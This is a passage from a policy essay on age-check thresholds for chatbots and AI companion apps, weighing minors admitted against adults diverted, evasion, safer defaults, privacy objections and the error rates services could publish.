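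The switch points come from comparing neighbouring columns. Raising the challenge age *T* from 22 to 25 keeps out 180 more minors and diverts 5,130 more adults, or 28.5 adults for each extra minor kept out. Raising it from 25 to 28 keeps out 20 more minors and diverts 5,760 more adults, or 288 for each extra minor. A challenge age of 22 is therefore best if admitting a minor is less than about 30 times as bad as diverting an adult, 25 is best if it is about 30 to 300 times as bad, and 28 is best above that.

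NIST rounds its rates to a tenth of a percentage point, which barely affects the lower figure but makes the upper one rough. The 20 minors could be anywhere from 10 to 30, so the switch point could be anywhere from about 190 to 580.

A bigger problem is that the published rates for minors seem to weight the youngest too heavily. If all the minors were 17, raising *T* from 22 to 25 would keep out between 260 and 760 of them, and raising it to 28 would keep out another 190. The switch points would fall to between 7 and 20 for the first step and about 30 for the second. On those figures, the conventional Challenge 25 is the best choice only for a fairly narrow range of ratios, and a companion app whose operator takes the risk to minors seriously should use 28. Raising *T* from 28 to 31 could be worthwhile only if *r* were above about 117, because Regula's algorithm passes only 0.5 percent of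 17-year-olds at 28, which leaves few to stop.

The share of minors among visitors matters as much as the ratio. If one visitor in 100 were a minor instead of one in ten, every switch point would be 11 times higher, so a chatbot that helps people with their tax returns could reasonably use a low challenge age or no check at all. The switch points are lower when many visitors are minors. If all the minors are 17 in the earlier example of 8,800 minors and 9,000 adults aged 18 to 20, raising *T* from 25 to 28 keeps out 167 more minors and diverts 534 more adults, or about three adults per minor. Services that use the same software may therefore need different challenge ages, because their visitors differ.

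### When evasion matters more than the threshold

The figures above leave out minors who use an adult's face or avoid the check. These minors get in at any threshold, and the false positive rate applies only to minors who show their own face.

Evasion hardly changes which challenge age is best, but even at fairly low rates it matters more than the choice. At 10 percent evasion, the lower switch point, calculated from NIST's published rates, moves from 28.5 to about 32. If 2 percent of the 10,000 minors evade the check, 200 get in. That is more than the 180 kept out by raising *T* from 22 to 25, or the 190 kept out by raising it from 25 to 28 when all the minors are 17. If 10 percent evade it, 1,000 get in, which is more than the difference between the laxest and the strictest of the three settings, at most 950 minors even if all of them are 17. The 1,200 minors whom OpenAI's predictor would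 miss have the same effect, although they needn't do anything to evade it.

A stricter threshold could also increase evasion. Each minor who fails the selfie check has a reason to ask an older brother to take it or to borrow a driving licence. If raising the threshold from 25 to 28 increased the evasion rate by two percentage points, the 190 minors it stopped at the camera would get in another way. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

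### Strict checks for companion apps

Supporters of strict age checks for companion apps have a strong argument. An adult who is wrongly refused can correct the mistake with a passport, but a child who is wrongly admitted may be permanently harmed. The apps also have little room for compromise, because open-ended conversation is the product. On this view, wrongly admitting a child is at least hundreds of times as bad as wrongly refusing an adult, and the service should use a challenge age of 28 or ask every new user for a document.

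Some campaigners would extend this to ChatGPT. The Institute has called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company can offer them a safe version, and Fowler argues for making it 18+ in the meantime. If ChatGPT had a billion weekly users, 100 million of them minors, a face check with Regula's error rates would require about 113 million adults to show a document. It would also let through 2.4 million minors if all 100 million looked like 17-year-olds.

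One objection to the strict position is that lawsuits don't give a rate of harm, so a ratio in the hundreds is a judgement and not a finding. Another is that teenagers would lose access to something useful. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* points out that children have rights to information and expression as well as protection, and that protecting them may infringe those rights. This objection is strong for a general assistant. According to the Institute's own census, two thirds of American 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots, and many of them use one for schoolwork. The objection is much weaker for an app whose purpose is to simulate a girlfriend. Strict checks on companion apps seem justified on present evidence, though more as a precaution than as a proven remedy.

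### Safer defaults for everyone

A service can also reduce the harm its mistakes cause. If the ordinary version of a chatbot didn't pose as a lover, encourage dependence or give instructions for self-harm, a 15-year-old who reached it by mistake would come to less harm. That would lower *r* in the formula, so the service could accept a laxer threshold and divert fewer adults. Safer defaults require no selfies, and they also protect minors who get past every check and adults in a crisis, who need a referral as much at 19 as at 17. UK data protection rules already allow this approach. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* describes the children's code as letting a service treat all its users as children instead of finding out who they are.

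The objection to giving everyone the teenage version of a chatbot is that it restricts adults unnecessarily. OpenAI defends its age prediction partly as a way to treat adults like adults, and a novelist writing a violent scene has a fair complaint if the chatbot refuses because a teenager might be reading. The approach also can't work for a product whose selling point is sexual content, and some protections, such as alerts to parents, depend on knowing which accounts belong to minors. Above all, the teenage protections have to work, and a service whose teenage version missed a quarter of crisis referrals would gain little by extending that version to everyone.

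These objections apply to giving everyone the full teenage version, but not to giving everyone part of it. Few adults would object to a chatbot that never claims to have feelings and that mentions a helpline when one is needed. A service could apply such rules to all its users and require the age check only for contested material, such as graphic violence and sexual role play. That seems the best policy for general assistants.

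### No face checks at all

Opponents of face checks can object most strongly that the formula above counts only errors. Adults who pass still have to show their faces to use a lawful service. If everyone in the example takes the check, 90,000 adults give a selfie so that the service can stop at most 9,760 minors. Some of those adults will then avoid private subjects such as an illness or an affair, and the company or its contractor may leak the selfies or later use them for other purposes. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* lists surveillance, exclusion and censorship among the side effects and warns that checks could close off the internet for everyone.

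The calculation can also include the burden of taking the selfie. Assume that 10 percent of minors evade the check, so that it stops about 8,800. If adults mind the selfie a tenth as much as a second check, the face check is worth having when *r* is above about 2.3. If they mind both equally, *r* has to be above about 12. Someone who accepts this reasoning but still opposes the face check therefore has to believe either that people value their anonymity very highly or that admitting a minor does little harm. The latter may be true for a homework assistant, but it is hard to defend for a companion app.

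Many opponents would reject any calculation that weighs these harms against each other. They would say that losing the right to read and speak anonymously is more than a nuisance, and that one person's lost freedom can't be measured against another person's safety. The calculation can't resolve this objection. In practice, though, refusing face checks may not leave people with more privacy. Where the law requires an age check, the likely substitute is an identity document, which reveals more than a selfie does.

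ChatGPT's arrangement partly answers the objection. Users generally don't have to verify their age to keep using the teenage version, although the help page mentions a separate notice that requires some users to do so by a deadline. The help page also says that people who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can verify it with Persona instead, if their account has that option. Adults concerned about privacy can still avoid having their behaviour analysed only by submitting a selfie or a document.

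### What a service should publish

Outsiders can't do any of these calculations for a real chatbot because the companies don't release the inputs. OpenAI's current help page gives no error rates. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that experts think the company must prove it can be trusted before such products are accepted. OpenAI would need to publish only a few numbers to do this.

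| Figure to publish | What an outsider could work out from it |
|---|---|
| Challenge age and software version | Whether independent tests cover the same product |
| Share of minors who pass, for each year of age, with the number tested | How many minors the check admits, whatever their mix of ages |
| The same shares by sex and ethnic group | Which children the check protects least |
| Share of adults sent to a second check, by age | The burden on young adults, which an overall average hides |
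| Both error rates of any predictor used first | How many minors never reach the face check |
| Number of people at each step, and results of second checks and appeals | How many adults are stuck in the wrong version |

The error rates have to be measured at the service's own threshold and on its own users' selfies. A supplier's average error or results on visa photographs are not enough.

A service can easily measure its errors on adults, but minors who pass don't report themselves. It could pay families to have children of known ages go through the live check on their own phones. If about 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds pass, measuring that rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,600 of them, a small expense for a company with a billion users. For software that predicts age from account data, a cheaper test is to use accounts that parents have linked to their own. The service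 could hide the stated birth date from the software and count how many of these accounts it classifies as adult. Children with linked accounts are probably more honest about their age than other children, so the true miss rate is likely to be higher than the test shows.

The pass rate on a second check also needs careful interpretation. In the example where everyone takes the face check, 21,100 people go on to the second check, and 9,760 of them are minors who ought to fail it. If every adult passed and every minor failed, the pass rate would be 54 percent. If only 40 percent passed, all of them adults, about 2,900 other adults would have failed or given up, but a service couldn't tell that from the pass rate alone. It would have to ask a sample of the people who dropped out why they did.

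A company can publish how often its age predictor fails while keeping the predictor's signals secret. Companies may object that published rates would show teenagers which app is easiest to fool. This objection has some merit, but teenagers already learn this from each other, and a figure such as 2.4 percent doesn't help a teenager get past the check. The more serious worry is that each company will test its predictor on faces that make it look accurate, so an outside tester should measure the rates and report them separately for 14-year-olds and 17-year-olds.
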